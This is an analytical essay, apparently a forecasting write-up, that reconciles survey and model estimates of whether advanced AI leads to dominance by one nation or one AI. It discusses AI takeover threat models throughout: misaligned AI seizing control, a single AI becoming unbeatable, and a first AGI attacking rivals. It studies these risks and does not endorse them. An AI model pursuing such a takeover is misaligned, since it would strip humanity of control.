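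Anthis's estimate is also 75%. One person could therefore hold both the lowest and the highest headline estimates, 17% and 75%, without contradiction. The 58-point gap is exactly the size of the essay's catastrophe category, so it is not evidence that Anthis's views differ from the essay's. They may still differ, partly because Anthis sets an easier test.

### How often a catastrophe leaves one AI in charge

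The best available evidence on s is old. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 people working on AI safety and governance who were contacted in August 2020. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. The scenario in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of complete world domination had a mean probability between 15% and 18%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. If s is set to these means, the essay's beliefs give a 25% to 27% chance that one nation or one AI dominates.

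That is probably too low, since the survey's catastrophes include wars between humans and deliberate misuse of AI, while most of the essay's are AI takeovers. Misaligned AI takes control in three of the survey's scenarios, which had similar mean probabilities, so the single-AI version makes up about a third of their combined probability. Setting s to one third gives a total of 36%. The single-AI scenario also requires a quick rise to power, which excludes an AI that gains control slowly or one that defeats its rivals only after humans have lost control.

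The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario, though *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* suggests that some may have done so only because they came to expect other catastrophes to happen first.

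More recent scenarios suggest that several AIs could be involved. The essay says its catastrophe most closely matches two published stories, including the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about competition between an American company and a Chinese one. In that ending, the American system Agent-5 cooperates with DeepCent, the Chinese side. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, calls this implausible because Agent-5 is so much more powerful, which might suggest that the stronger system would end up ruling alone. But the critique also predicts that other large American companies would remain in the race, which would put more AIs in contention.

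AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from that more crowded race. Several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the scenario gives the leading developer two strong rivals, each only a month behind. Small leads make it more likely that several capable AIs exist when humans lose control, but power may not stay divided, because one AI can still defeat the others. If we take s to be between 15% and 50%, which is a judgment and not a survey result, the essay's estimates imply a 25% to 46% chance that one nation or one AI dominates, a much narrower range than the 17% to 75% that is logically possible.

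The total rises again if the question is about a singleton, because the essay's 25% for multipolar outcomes includes a joint international project. The story of the project that gets caught ends in the same joint project. In another story, rival nations deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets ahead, until they agree a treaty, enforced by superintelligent systems, that permanently prevents any nation from conquering the others. Bostrom would count even a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it coordinated behaviour across world society, so a treaty with permanent machine enforcement plausibly qualifies too. If all of the 25% counts, the chance of a singleton is 42% excluding AI-run outcomes, 61% if a third of catastrophes leave one AI in charge, and 100% if all of them do.

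### Borrowing another forecaster's estimate of catastrophe

A reader may accept the essay's view of how nations will behave but find its 58% chance of catastrophe too high. The obvious fix is to keep the 40% and multiply it by a different chance of avoiding catastrophe. Two surveys from 2026 offer alternatives.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. If the 40% is held fixed, the median risk gives a 30% chance that one nation dominates (40% of the remaining 75%), and the mean gives 26%.

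Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports much lower figures from the ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) of LEAP, the institute's expert panel. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. If the 40% is held fixed, the chance of dominance by one nation is 39% with the lower risk and 36% with the higher.

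To combine the LEAP figures into one, we need the probability of each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier wave gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a flaw in those weights. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose it should answer 23%, even if they expected most of the panel to say that progress had been slower. The LEAP team has since corrected its wording. The error hardly matters for this conversion, because any weights leave the risk between 2% and 10% and the chance of dominance between 36% and 39%.

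#### What counts as a catastrophe

The two surveys asked about different events. LEAP defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A pandemic that AI helped to create could meet that definition by killing 15% of humanity, but it would fall outside the summit's question if the survivors remained fully in charge. The summit's question would also cover an AI takeover in which nobody died, which LEAP's definition excludes. The same LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, so their low figures for catastrophe don't mean they think AI is harmless.

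The essay's 40% applies to futures in which humanity keeps control, so it should be combined with a risk estimate that includes bloodless takeovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LEAP's kind of catastrophe has a 10% chance, that humanity recovers from half of these, and that a bloodless takeover has a further 10% chance. The essay's kind of catastrophe then has a 15% chance. If the 40% stays fixed, the overall chance is 34% (40% of the remaining 85%), compared with 36% using the unadjusted LEAP figure.

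The summit's question never mentions AI, and one respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human were gone. Others might count a human dictatorship as the disempowerment of everyone else. Part of the 25% would then consist of unipolar outcomes, which multiplying 40% by the remaining 75% would miss.

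The possibility that AGI never arrives matters more for the LEAP figures than any of this. The essay all but assumes superintelligence, whereas the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's previous LEAP wave gave AGI before 2100 only an 80% chance. Futures without AGI contain neither a catastrophe caused by AGI nor AI-driven dominance. If every AI catastrophe requires AGI, a 2% risk leaves 78% of futures with AGI and without catastrophe, and 40% of that is 31%. Allowing for non-arrival lowers the answer by about eight points, while raising the risk from 2% to 10% lowers it by about three.

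#### Who answered

The gap between the summit's 25% and LEAP's 2% to 10% also has to do with who was asked. In a comment on the summit results, one critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, gave them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, then polled them and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter noted that people who aren't very worried about AI seldom become AI safety leaders.

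The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, and had already warned in their write-up that the sample probably leans towards concern. They disputed how much the memos had influenced the answers. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, and the organisers chose which memos to feature only until attendees' votes took over soon afterwards.

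This is a fair answer to the criticism that the memos shaped the results, which was aimed mainly at the survey's questions about priorities, but it doesn't remove the selection bias. The summit's median is best read as the view of people already working on the problem, and it is probably higher than a broad sample of AI experts would give. Within the field, the direction of the bias is less clear. One commenter listed both a campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning among the groups outside the dominant cluster, and these two would probably pull the median in opposite directions.

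### Why the 40% may not stay fixed

So far, each conversion has changed the risk and kept the 40%. But the 40% already depends on the risk. Let a be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after an attempt at dominance, and b the chance after an attempt at a balance. With dominance attempted 2/3 of the time, the chance of a unipolar outcome given no catastrophe is:

P(U | no catastrophe) = (2/3)a ÷ [(2/3)a + (1/3)b] = 2a ÷ (2a + b)

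The essay's chances of survival, 1/4 if someone tries to dominate and 3/4 otherwise, give 40%. If the two chances were equal, whether at 30% or at 95%, the answer would be 67%. The figure is lower only because the essay puts the risk of catastrophe so much higher when someone tries to dominate.

At a 25% risk of catastrophe, the 40% and the 2/3 cannot both be right on the essay's method. Out of 100 futures, 75 avoid catastrophe. If 40% of those are unipolar, 30 are unipolar and 45 are multipolar. But the leading project attempts a balance in only 33 of the 100, so at most 33 can be multipolar and at least 42 must be unipolar. The same contradiction appears at any risk below 44%, a range that includes the mean and median of the summit survey and both LEAP figures.

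There are several ways to remove it. The leading project might attempt dominance less often, in at most 55% of futures if the risk is 25%. Or attempts at dominance might sometimes fail harmlessly. For example, if both paths have a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and 60% of the surviving attempts at dominance succeed, then 30% of futures are unipolar and 45% multipolar, as the simple conversion requires. A reader who uses the 40% assumes one of these things, probably without realising it.

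The right replacement for the 40% depends on why the reader thinks the risk is lower. The reader may think powerful AI is easier to control than the essay assumes. Nations would then behave as before, but more of their attempts at dominance would leave the nation in charge rather than its AI. Or the reader may think nations are more likely to cooperate. Each path would then be as dangerous as before, but fewer projects would take the dangerous one. The table shows what each reason implies for the chance that one nation dominates.

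| Risk of catastrophe | 40% held fixed | AI is easier to control | Nations cooperate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (summit mean) | 26% | 33% to 44% | 4.5% |
| 25% (summit median) | 30% | 42% to 50% | 0% |
| 10% (LEAP, rapid progress) | 36% | 57% to 60% | Impossible |
| 2% (LEAP, slow progress) | 39% | about 65% | Impossible |

The "easier to control" column keeps the 2/3 chance that someone attempts dominance and assumes that attempting dominance is never safer than attempting a balance. Its lower figures apply if attempts at a balance never end in catastrophe, and its higher figures apply if both paths are equally safe. The "cooperate more" column keeps the essay's survival chances of 1/4 for dominance and 3/4 for a balance. Since an attempt at a balance then carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, cooperation alone can't bring the total risk below 25%, and it reaches 25% only if nobody attempts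 dominance.

Of two people who start from the essay's model and put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, one could therefore put the chance of dominance by one nation at 0% and the other at 50%. Taking the risk of catastrophe from a survey doesn't settle which of them is right, because a percentage alone doesn't show why the respondents chose it.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers some independent support for the essay's view that survival depends heavily on the path. It puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The higher figure happens to equal the essay's risk for attempts at dominance. The lower figure is well below the essay's 25% for attempts at a balance. Using 7% instead would reduce the chance of dominance given no catastrophe from 40% to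 35%.

However, Greenblatt's plans differ in how much political will and time go into safety, not directly in who ends up with power. In one, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work. That plan could end in American dominance without the headlong race that makes the essay's path to dominance so deadly. If a leader with that much time made its attempt at dominance as safe as a balance of power, the chance of dominance given no catastrophe would be 67%, even if nations were no more eager to dominate than the essay assumes.

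## A scenario tree that assumes AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives odds of dominance only for futures that avoid catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from May 2023, estimates how often a single AI dominates in futures where AGI causes a catastrophe.

The essay was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The contest received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked entrants to assume that someone develops AGI by 2070 and to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over it. The essay's estimate was about 6%, with another 6% for existential catastrophes in which people stay in control of the AI, such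 as a pandemic that someone engineers with its help.

The entry estimates polarity only as an intermediate step toward those two numbers, so the estimate is conditional on AGI by 2070 and, given that, on a catastrophe that AGI causes or makes worse. The inputs are best guesses without ranges.

### Multiplying out the branches

The tree divides catastrophes four times, by the intensity of competition to build AI, takeoff speed, polarity and alignment (whether the AI is trying to do what its operator wants). Competition counts as intense if AI companies or countries try to win at all costs for more than a year. A country might do this by spending over 1% of its GDP on AI research.

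| Competition and takeoff | Share of catastrophes | Unipolar within the branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense (60%), fast (50%) | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
| Intense (60%), slow (50%) | 30% | 30% | 9 points |
| Mild (40%), fast (30%) | 12% | 75% | 9 points |
| Mild (40%), slow (70%) | 28% | 50% | 14 points |
| Total | 100% | | 50 points |

Unipolar worlds thus make up half of the tree's catastrophes. Fast takeoffs account for 42 of the 100 points, and 27 of those are unipolar, so the chance of a unipolar world given a catastrophe and a fast takeoff is 64%. With a slow takeoff, the chance is 23 out of 58, or 40%.

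The entry's summary table gives slightly different figures, 54% for unipolar and 46% for multipolar, and the text describes unipolar scenarios as more likely in the tree. The 54% matches the plain average of the four branch values (60, 30, 75 and 50), which gives the mild-and-fast branch the same weight as the others although it holds only 12% of the catastrophes. The table's 40% for fast takeoff is also a plain average, of 50 and 30, and the weighted figure is 42%. The error is small, but it makes unipolar worlds look more likely than multipolar ones, which the branch values don't support.

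Some of the inputs matter less than they appear to. If competition were certain to be intense, the unipolar share would be 45%, and if it were certain to be mild, 57.5%. The evidence on competition is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread American belief that a race with China is under way, but argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Settling how intense competition will be would move the tree's answer by a few points. The entry's stated reason for the 50% under mild competition and slow takeoff is uncertainty about which of the two has the larger effect. Using 30% or 70% instead would give a total of 44% or 56%.

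The entry's definition of "unipolar" is narrow in that one AI must become unbeatable before anyone else has built an AGI. If two AGIs exist and one later defeats the other, that world counts as multipolar, even though a single actor ends up in charge. However, 55% of the catastrophes in the entry count as recoverable, and an AI that dominates during one of these may not stay dominant.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which also assumed an AI catastrophe, gave a median of 10% to 12.5% for takeover by a single hostile AI. This is consistent with the tree's 50%, because the survey's scenario corresponds to a small part of the tree, where takeoff is fast, the world is unipolar, the AI is misaligned and people lose control of it. Multiplying the branches gives 18% for the first three conditions together. The entry's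 probability of losing control is at most 70%, so the scenario covers at most 13% of the tree's catastrophes.

The survey was about existential catastrophes, which make up 45% of the catastrophes in the tree. The entry gives every catastrophe at most an 80% chance of being unrecoverable, so the scenario can account for at most 23% of existential catastrophes. That limit is well above the survey's median. The tree and the survey agree closely on the broader question of loss of control, which accounts for 49% of the tree's existential catastrophes. The survey's median respondent gave 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes over.

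### Removing the two conditions

According to the entry, the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is 26%. Out of 100 futures with AGI by 2070, 26 contain a catastrophe, and 13 of those are unipolar. The tree doesn't cover the other 74, so the chance of a unipolar outcome given AGI by 2070 could be anywhere from 13%, if none of them is unipolar, to 87%, if all of them are.

The entry puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at 65% or more. Multiplying the conditional range by 65% gives an unconditional probability of about 8.5% to 56.5% that AGI built by 2070 leads to dominance. If dominance by a later AGI also counts, the upper bound rises to 91.5%, because the remaining 35% of futures could all be unipolar too.

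#### Where the 65% and the 26% come from

The 65% comes from a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The model forecasts "transformative AI", which is defined by how large an effect it has on the world. The entry's AGI must be able to do all economically valuable cognitive work as well as a human professional, with less than a year of adaptation for each task. Either could arrive without the other. Carlsmith also personally estimates a chance of about 65% that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works, but this is a third event.

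The 26% combines this figure with two forecasts by Metaculus users. In May 2023 they gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They also gave a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying the two forecasts gives 17%, and dividing that by 65% gives 26%.

The division is correct only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a world that had AGI by 2070. Some might follow a later AGI or involve AI that falls short of AGI, and those shouldn't count. The 65% was also a minimum, and a larger divisor would give a smaller result. So 26% is the highest value these inputs allow for catastrophes of this kind.

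But the 26% also leaves out some catastrophes that could easily be unipolar outcomes. The Metaculus questions count only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, while the entry's own list includes some that need not kill anyone, such as stable totalitarianism, in which a small group gains unprecedented power and keeps it.

#### Updating the inputs

Since 2023, forecasters have changed their estimates for both the arrival of AGI and a catastrophe. Metaculus's October 2026 forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI by late 2036, so the chance by 2070 must be higher. On an earlier copy of the question, forecasters gave a 1.7% chance to a date after 2199, which suggests a ceiling of about 98%. The calculations below assume 95%. The medians from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 imply a lower chance by 2070, between 60% and 80%, so the old 65% is still reasonable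 for them.

Forecasts have changed more on catastrophe. The forecast on Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) was 35% in August 2025, close to the 38% of 2023. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* put the chance that a global catastrophe would be due to AI at 25%, down from 46%. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a catastrophe due to AI, roughly half the earlier 17%.

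| Inputs | Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | Unipolar, given AGI by 2070 | Unipolar through AGI built by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the entry (65% arrival) | 26% | 13% to 87% | 8.5% to 56.5% |
| 95% arrival, same risk given AGI | 26% | 13% to 87% | 12% to 83% |
| 95% arrival, same overall risk (17%) | 18% | 9% to 91% | 8.5% to 86.5% |
| 95% arrival, newer overall risk (9%) | 9% | 5% to 95% | 4% to 91% |

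The second and third rows differ because there are two reasons to raise the arrival estimate. A reader who thinks that AGI has become more likely since 2023, and no safer, should keep the 26% risk of catastrophe given AGI. The overall risk then rises from 17% to 25%. A reader may instead think that the Metaculus users behind the 17% were always nearly certain that AGI would arrive by 2070. In that case, it was a mistake to divide their 17% by somebody else's 65%, and the risk given AGI should have been 18%.

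Carlsmith's figures partly support the second view. In April 2021, the median Metaculus date for AGI was 2038, and forecasters gave a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. People with those expectations would probably have put the chance of AGI by 2070 well above 65%.

The lower bound in the third row is the same as in the entry because the overall risk is fixed at 17% and half of the catastrophes are unipolar. The arrival estimate cancels out, since the calculation divides by it and then multiplies by it. More confidence that AGI is coming raises only the upper bound.

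*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* acknowledges that the 26% is a stopgap and that a different value would scale all its probability estimates by the same factor. This holds for its risk estimates, but a lower risk of catastrophe widens the range for the probability of a unipolar outcome at both ends, because the tree then describes a smaller share of futures. With the newest inputs, the tree's 50% is compatible with almost any overall probability of a unipolar outcome.

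### How assuming a catastrophe distorts the estimate

It is tempting to narrow these ranges by supposing that the 50% also holds in futures without a catastrophe. That works only if unipolar and multipolar worlds are equally prone to catastrophe. Bayes' rule shows what happens if they aren't. With C for a catastrophe, U for a unipolar world, M for a multipolar one, and AGI by 2070 assumed throughout:

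P(U|C) = P(C|U)P(U) ÷ [P(C|U)P(U) + P(C|M)P(M)]

An estimate based only on catastrophes will misjudge how common unipolar worlds are unless they are as dangerous as multipolar ones. If unipolar worlds are more dangerous, they will be overrepresented among catastrophes and the estimate will be too high; if they are less dangerous, it will be too low.

Let r be the risk of catastrophe in unipolar worlds divided by the risk in multipolar ones. Because the tree's figure is exactly 50%, the corrected probability is P(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + r). The table applies this formula to several invented values of r and keeps the overall risk at 26%.

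| Risk in unipolar worlds relative to multipolar ones (invented) | Risk if unipolar | Risk if multipolar | Unipolar, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times | 52% | 17% | 25% |
| Twice | 39% | 19.5% | 33% |
| Equal | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| Half | 19.5% | 39% | 67% |
| One third | 17% | 52% | 75% |

In the "twice" row, for example, 13 of every 100 AGI futures are unipolar catastrophes, and these make up 39% of all unipolar futures, so 33 of the 100 must be unipolar. The bounds of 13% and 87% come from the most extreme ratios, where every world of one kind ends in catastrophe and only 15% of the other kind do. Few people would defend either extreme, so even a rough estimate of the ratio narrows the range a great deal.

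#### What the alignment branches suggest

In the tree's last division, AGI is misaligned more often in the multipolar branch than in the unipolar one for every combination of competition and takeoff speed. The gap is widest when competition is intense and takeoff is fast (80% against 70%), and is five points in the other three cases. Overall, AGI is misaligned in 66% of the multipolar catastrophes and 62% of the unipolar ones. If misaligned AGI is more likely than aligned AGI to cause a catastrophe, this suggests that multipolar worlds are more dangerous and that the 50% is too low.

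The effect is small. Suppose that only alignment affects the risk of catastrophe and, as an extreme case, that misaligned AGI always leads to one. The 64% of the tree's catastrophes that involve misaligned AGI then account for all misaligned futures, which are 17% of all AGI futures. In the other 83%, AGI is aligned, and 53% of the tree's aligned branches are unipolar. The chance of a unipolar outcome given AGI by 2070 is then 52%, two points above the uncorrected figure.

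The alignment percentages are also conditional on a catastrophe, so they are not estimates of how often AGI would be misaligned in multipolar worlds generally. A high rate of misalignment among multipolar catastrophes could mean that multipolar worlds produce more misaligned AGI, or that aligned AGI rarely leads to catastrophe in those worlds.

According to the entry, intense competition and fast takeoff may also raise the risk of catastrophe. The size of these effects is unknown, so the doublings used here are invented. If intense competition doubled the risk, the 50% estimate would be corrected to 52%, because intense competition would be overrepresented among catastrophes and its branches are mostly multipolar. If fast takeoff doubled the risk, the corrected estimate would be 46%. If intense competition, fast takeoff and misalignment each doubled the risk, the effects would almost cancel,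 and the corrected estimate would be 49.5%. The bias can be large only if polarity itself makes a large difference to the risk.

#### Whether polarity itself makes catastrophe more likely

The entry suggests that multipolar worlds may be more dangerous than unipolar ones, though it doesn't estimate by how much. Rendall and colleagues give reasons why rivalry could be deadly. Governments that are losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. A country that fears losing its nuclear deterrent to a rival's superintelligence may be quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded.

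These dangers come from the race, however, and one side can still win it. If two powers compete for years and one then achieves dominance without a war, the outcome is unipolar, but the risks along the way were the same as in a race that ended in a stalemate. If war breaks out before either side wins, no AI has become unbeatable, so the tree would presumably count the catastrophe as multipolar, even if one side had been about to win. The catastrophes would then include many unfinished races, which would make multipolar worlds look more common than they are when races run to completion.

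Other considerations suggest that unipolar worlds are more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that if people lose control of a superintelligence, it might end up at the top of the world order, with no rival strong enough to stop it. Stable totalitarianism is also easier to maintain without rivals. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the risk of catastrophe three times as high when the leading project attempts dominance as when it attempts a balance. If the same ratio held between unipolar and multipolar worlds, the tree's 50% would fall to 25%. But this ratio compares attempts, and the ratio for outcomes could be quite different.

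With arguments on both sides and no measurements, it seems reasonable to allow for a factor of two in the odds in either direction, for a 33% to 67% chance of a unipolar outcome given AGI by 2070. This range is a judgment, but unlike the bounds, it doesn't depend on whether the risk of catastrophe is 26% or 9%. Multiplying it by a 95% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 gives 32% to 63%, and multiplying it by the entry's 65% gives 22% to 43%, plus whatever an AGI built after 2070 would add.

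## Takeoff speed and lead time as conditions

In the contest tree, the probability of a unipolar world is 64% after a fast takeoff and 40% after a slow one. Converting such figures requires knowing what counted as "fast", because forecasters use the word for quite different events.

### What counts as fast

So far, a fast takeoff has meant that AI goes from roughly human level to vastly more capable within about a year. Under a common alternative definition, takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year without first having doubled over some four-year period. Forecasters can also condition on the pace of research, for example on a threefold speed-up in AI progress.

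These events can easily happen at different times. An economy that doubles in four years grows at about 19% a year, just below the 20–30% that counts as transformative in the Metaculus singleton question. If growth holds at 20% for four years, any later takeoff counts as slow under the economic definition, even if AI then goes from human level to superintelligence in a month. A company could also build superintelligence in secret within weeks of AGI, and the economy might take years to respond.

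A threefold speed-up is a rate rather than a length of time. Tripling today's pace would shorten a six-year step from AGI to superintelligence to two years, which is still slow, and an 18-month step to six months. A smaller speed-up has already happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. No developer became dominant as a result.

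Writers also define the start and end of takeoff differently. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the contest entry the tree comes from, cites the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of a chance of more than 80% that takeoff lasts less than ten years. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, well before AGI. For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, takeoff ends once an AGI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, which may happen before it is superintelligent.

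Moving an estimate from one condition to another therefore takes extra information. Suppose a forecaster gives a unipolar outcome a 60% chance if superintelligence follows AGI within a year and 10% otherwise. Someone else asks for the chance given a threefold speed-up. The forecaster must first decide how likely the speed-up is to produce such a short takeoff. If the answer is 30%, the new estimate is 60% of 30% plus 10% of 70%, or 25%. Even this assumes that the speed-up affects dominance only through the length of takeoff. (All these figures are invented.)

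### Lead time against takeoff length

Under the contest entry's criterion, a world is unipolar if one AI becomes unbeatable before anyone else has built an AGI. We can model this using the condition in the entry's appendix, that the leader wins if its lead time is longer than its takeoff.

The entry gives a median gap of 0.74 years between record-setting AI systems. To get probabilities from this, we also need to know how much leads vary. An exponential spread is a simple assumption: half of all leads exceed 0.74 years, a quarter exceed twice that, and so on. With D for the length of takeoff and m for the median lead, both in years, the chance of a unipolar outcome is:

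P(U | takeoff lasts D) = 2^(−D/m)

For a one-year takeoff, the exponent is −1.35 and the chance is 39%. The next table gives the chance for each of four takeoff lengths and the average of those chances, using invented weights.

| Takeoff length | Invented weight | Chance of a unipolar outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 20% | 79% | 15.8 points |
| Six months | 20% | 63% | 12.5 points |
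| One year | 30% | 39% | 11.8 points |
| Two years | 30% | 15% | 4.6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 45% |

The 45% estimate no longer depends on takeoff speed, but it is still conditional on someone building AGI. Multiplying it by a 90% chance of AGI lowers it to about 40%.

Putting the average takeoff length, about 12.6 months, into the formula gives 37%, which is eight points too low. This is because a takeoff shorter than average raises the chance of dominance by more than a takeoff longer by the same amount reduces it.

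In the model, the chance of a unipolar outcome given fast takeoff also depends on the cut-off for "fast". Under these beliefs, it is 57% if fast means a year or less and 71% if it means six months or less.

Suppose the median lead is six months and takeoff lasts a year, so that the leader has a 25% chance of finishing takeoff before the runner-up arrives. If all AI progress becomes three times as fast, the lead and the takeoff both shrink to a third of their length, and the chance is still 25%. If only the leader speeds up, because only the leader has an AGI to do its research, takeoff shrinks to four months while the median lead stays at six, and the chance rises to 63%. A forecast "given a threefold speed-up" therefore means little unless it specifies who speeds up.

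### How long are the leads?

The 0.74-year figure is weak evidence. The appendix lists nine gaps between successive record-holders for the computing power used in training, ranging from about a week to almost 11 years. Their median is 0.61 years, not 0.74. If a tenth, longer gap was left out of the table, that would explain most of the difference. Using 0.61 years lowers the chance for a one-year takeoff from 39% to 32%.

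Each gap also runs from one record to the next, so it doesn't measure a lead, which is the time a rival takes to match a record. AlphaCode and Chinchilla, two consecutive entries on the list, both came from DeepMind.

The nine gaps don't fit the exponential assumption well either. Five of them (56%) exceed three months, compared with 79% on the exponential curve, and three (33%) exceed two years, compared with 15%. These errors largely cancel in the average, which is 42% if we use the nine gaps directly.

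Much better data now exist, and they suggest shorter leads. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures are for models, not companies. When a company replaces its own best model, the old model's stay ends but the company's lead continues, so seven weeks is probably too short an estimate of a company's typical lead.

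We can estimate the gap between companies from their index scores. In data that Epoch AI published in spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6 and Anthropic's 156.2. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's lead of 2.7 points over Google was worth about 2.3 months. The conversion to months is rough, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily. Epoch also found an average gap of eight points between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. That would be seven months at the same rate, but when Epoch measured the delay directly, it found four months.

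Other rankings also show the leading companies close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts four of them within 22 points of one another on a chess-style rating based on human votes. That gap implies that voters would prefer the top model to the fourth about 53% of the time. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI identical model scores in November.

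The gap between countries has been longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may be shrinking. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier.

| Evidence for the lead | Median used | Three-month takeoff | Six months | One year | Two years | Average |
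|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entry, 2023 | 0.74 years | 79% | 63% | 39% | 15% | 45% |
| US over China since 2023 | 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Frontier over Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | 51% | 26% | 7% | under 1% | 17% |
| OpenAI over Google, spring 2026 | 2.3 months | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 1% | 12% |
| Median stay of a model at the top | 7 weeks | 27% | 8% | 1% | under 1% | 7% |

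All the rows use the same invented weights for takeoff length and treat a single reading or an average as if it were a median. The exponential spread is probably too wide for the US and China. If the American lead stayed within its historical range of four to 14 months, the US would always win after a three-month takeoff and never after a two-year one.

The row to use depends on whether the rival is a company or a country. The most defensible figure is 12% for competition between companies and somewhere between 17% and 38% for competition between countries. All of these figures are below the 45% obtained using the 2023 gap.

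Public scores could still mislead about future leads. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do, and nobody outside the companies can compare those models. AGI might also come from an unexpected jump, as GPT-4 did on a smaller scale. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect unpredictable jumps to lengthen the lag between the first AGI and the second, and a crowded field of developers to shorten it.

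### Models in which takeoff length doesn't matter

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, *The Polarity Problem*, reaches a surprising conclusion: how long takeoff lasts has no effect on whether the outcome is unipolar. In their basic model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and the second builds a defence as soon as it can. Both must first go through a takeoff of the same length. The first AGI is ready to strike after its takeoff plus the time it needs for an attack. The second is safe after the lag between the two, plus its own takeoff, plus the time it needs for a defence. Takeoff appears on both sides and cancels, so the outcome is unipolar if:

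attack time < lag + defence time

The contest entry's criterion gives a different result because it assumes the runner-up is safe once it reaches AGI. *The Polarity Problem* assumes the runner-up is safe only once it has finished its takeoff and built a defence. With a lag of six months, a takeoff of one year, an attack that takes ten days and a defence that takes five days to build, the outcome is multipolar under the contest criterion because the lag is shorter than the takeoff. In *The Polarity Problem*, it is unipolar because the ten-day attack is much shorter than the lag plus the time needed to build the defence.

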